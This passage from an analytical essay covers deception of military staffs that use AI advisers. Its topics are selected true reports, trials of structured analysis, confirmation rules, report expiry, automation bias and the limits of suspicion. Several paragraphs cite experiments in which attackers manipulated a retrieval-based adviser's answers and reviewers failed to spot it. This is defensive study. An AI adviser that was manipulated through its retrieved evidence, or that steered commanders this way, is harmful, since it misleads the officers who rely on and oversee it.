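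Independent channels help if the opponent does not control them. The doctrine holds that a target with more sources is harder to deceive, but that a deception becomes more convincing as the deceiver manipulates more of those sources. Forty telephones and a shipping bulletin count as one channel because all their information comes from the same barges.

Heuer (1981) concluded in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach* that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. He was pessimistic even about channels that the deceiver does not control, because the target fits contrary information into its existing picture. A staff can partly guard against this by writing down in advance what each channel should show if the staff's current belief is wrong.

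The defender can also deny the opponent feedback. A deceiver needs to know whether the target believes the story, so the doctrine tells American planners to collect evidence of the target's reaction. The defender can conceal the brigade's movements and keep outsiders from querying the adviser. In the retrieval experiments, attackers who could query the system manipulated more answers than those who could not.

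Once the staff has confirmed a deception, the commander can ignore it, expose it, exploit it or attack the means behind it. Ignoring it in public protects the method of detection. To exploit it, the commander might keep the brigade ready for the south while sending a few lorries north to suggest that the display is working.

### Structured analysis in trials

Intelligence services also teach formal techniques for weighing evidence. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, and scores how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative scores for each hypothesis and ranks the one with the total closest to zero as the most likely.

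Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) rightly has the analyst ask whether the barges would also be in the north if the landing were coming in the south, but it ignores evidence that supports a hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four items strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly conflicts with it. ACH ranks that hypothesis below one with almost no support and one mild conflict. An opponent who knew that a staff used ACH might be able to mislead the staff with a single true report that conflicted with the right answer.

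Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that there is little evidence on whether such techniques work. Mandel and colleagues ran one of the few randomised trials, with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses and used it, while the others worked as they liked. All estimated which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, using 12 clues and full statistics on each tribe.

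Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not improve accuracy. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have had an error of 0.33. The ACH group judged the usefulness of individual clues much better, but this was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their final estimates.

Simple arithmetic helped far more. The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their totals averaged 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without it. Adjusting the probabilities to add up to 1 reduced the average error by 35 per cent, and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers increased the reduction to 61 per cent. Averaging the answers of only two or three analysts gave most of that further gain. But averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, so much of its benefit came from cancelling noise.

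The trial did not test resistance to deception, because the researchers told analysts to assume that the man had taken a truth serum, and every analyst had all 12 clues. Averaging would not remove an error that a selected set of clues had caused in every analyst.

### Delay, expiry and confirmation

Suppose a sceptical commander puts the chance of a northern landing at 60 per cent. The commander can order the brigade north now or wait 12 hours for a reconnaissance report that identifies the right port 85 per cent of the time. If a late order is worthless, waiting is better as long as the chance of being too late is below 29 per cent.

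A naive commander who puts the north at 90 per cent sees no reason to wait for the report. Even if it named the south, that commander would still put the north at 61 per cent and send the brigade there. Selected evidence can therefore both point to the wrong port and make further checks seem pointless.

A confirmation rule fixed in advance guards against this. It might require at least one supporting observation from a source the opponent does not control before the brigade goes all the way to either port. Until then, the brigade could move to a junction halfway between the ports, which keeps both options open.

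Expiry dates on reports would guard against outdated intelligence, which is one of the causes officials have given for the strike at Minab. The right date depends on how fast the fact changes, so a single date for the whole document store would not work. If a mobile launcher stays at a site for two days on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that it is still there after t days is e^(−t/2), which is 61 per cent after one day and 3 per cent after a week. A commander who wants to be at least 80 per cent sure would have to treat the report as expired after about 11 hours. For a bunker that stays in use for ten years on average, the same standard allows just over two years.

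All these rules slow decisions, and speed can matter more than accuracy. A crew with minutes to respond to a missile can't wait for a second source. An opponent who knows that the commander waits for sources to agree can also prolong the delay by releasing true reports that conflict. A confirmation rule therefore needs a deadline and a default action.

For slower decisions, AI may free up time for confirmation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle for planning American air sorties and see a chance to shorten it considerably. If AI cut it to 24 hours, a two-hour check would take up only a small part of the 48 hours saved. Pfaff argues that the advantage in war comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not just deciding faster. If an order written in seconds sends the brigade to the wrong port, the brigade loses a day driving there and another driving back.

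### What human reviewers catch

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. They expect it to be worst when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation under time pressure. They also warn that staff who defer to AI may lose the skill to make their own assessments. Their memo gives no measurements of either effect, so the debate experiments are a useful but indirect guide.

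The people in Khan and colleagues' experiment who heard one advocate were in much the same position as an officer reviewing an adviser's answer. The advocate was wrong half the time, and their accuracy was 78 per cent, so they missed at most 44 per cent of the wrong answers. Such frequent errors also keep reviewers alert, and officers may check an adviser that is usually right less carefully. Knowing that manipulation is possible may not help much. When researchers asked students to look for it in a manipulated retrieval system, most failed to identify the target.

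Reviewers probably do better if they commit to an answer before they confer. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote of people's separate answers, accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. Discussion after a debate left accuracy at about 62 per cent. Panels of identical AI judges that had to reach a consensus became less accurate. A staff could therefore have two or three officers write down their own estimates, ideally before they see the adviser's, and then average the officers' estimates.

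Because the sources behind the recommendation are all real, reviewers also need something to compare it with, such as the results of a randomly chosen flight over the south or a list of expected information that has not arrived.

### Recommendations on testing, training and accountability

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover AI systems that only advise. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems and to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI recommended the target or the use of lethal force. They also recommend careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, readable logs of the system's reasoning, legal reviews, and training for operators, commanders and technical staff.

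Review at every stage would take a lot of work. During Operation Epic Fury, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. At that rate, a 15-minute review of each target would take about 85 hours of work a day at each stage. If commanders don't provide enough staff, the review may become a formality.

In the opinion article *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes human verification of lethal actions, reports after operations, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. To investigate truth-only manipulation, a board would also need logs of the documents that the system retrieved but did not use, because logs of its reasoning alone would show sensible inferences from accurate reports.

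Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend testing on realistic simulated ranges and in trials under time pressure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to put new tools into command centres during real operations, so that users can give feedback and develop good practice. That is a good way to find software faults, but a commander misled by selected evidence may not notice anything to report. An exercise could measure the problem directly by giving one staff a full set of true reports and another staff a selection made by an opposing team, then comparing their decisions. Neither set of recommendations includes such a test.

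### The cost of suspicion

A defender can also suspect deception too readily. An account released by the CIA describes how James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence, came to treat virtually every major Soviet defector or volunteer as a KGB provocation. This harmed the agency's work against the Soviet Union for almost two decades, and veterans say it paralysed operations.

A CIA study of the affair known as the "Monster Plot" shows how suspicion can lead an agency to treat supporting evidence as a sign of deception. In 1964 the defector Yuri Nosenko suggested two Soviet officials abroad whom the CIA might recruit. The CIA had already heard of one of them from other sources, and that man had also been indiscreet. The division responsible took both facts as support for its suspicion that the KGB was offering him to the agency. If confirmation counts against a source, the source cannot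 prove that it is genuine.

The likelihood ratio limits how far suspicion should go. Sound suspicion can make a true report nearly worthless, but it seldom makes the report strong evidence of the opposite. If barges would appear in the north with probability 0.9 before a real northern landing, the most suspicious assumption is that they would certainly appear there before a southern one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, and a 50 per cent chance of a northern landing falls only to 47 per cent. It could fall further only if the commander thought that an opponent planning to land in the north would probably have hidden its barges.

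An opponent can also exploit a habit of discounting. If it learns that the commander treats every public sighting as a trick, it can assemble its barges in the north in full view and land there. The commander would have to guess how the opponent expects such sightings to be read, and could end up trusting them too much or too little. A randomly timed flight over both ports reduces the need to guess, because its result doesn't depend on what the opponent wanted the commander to believe.
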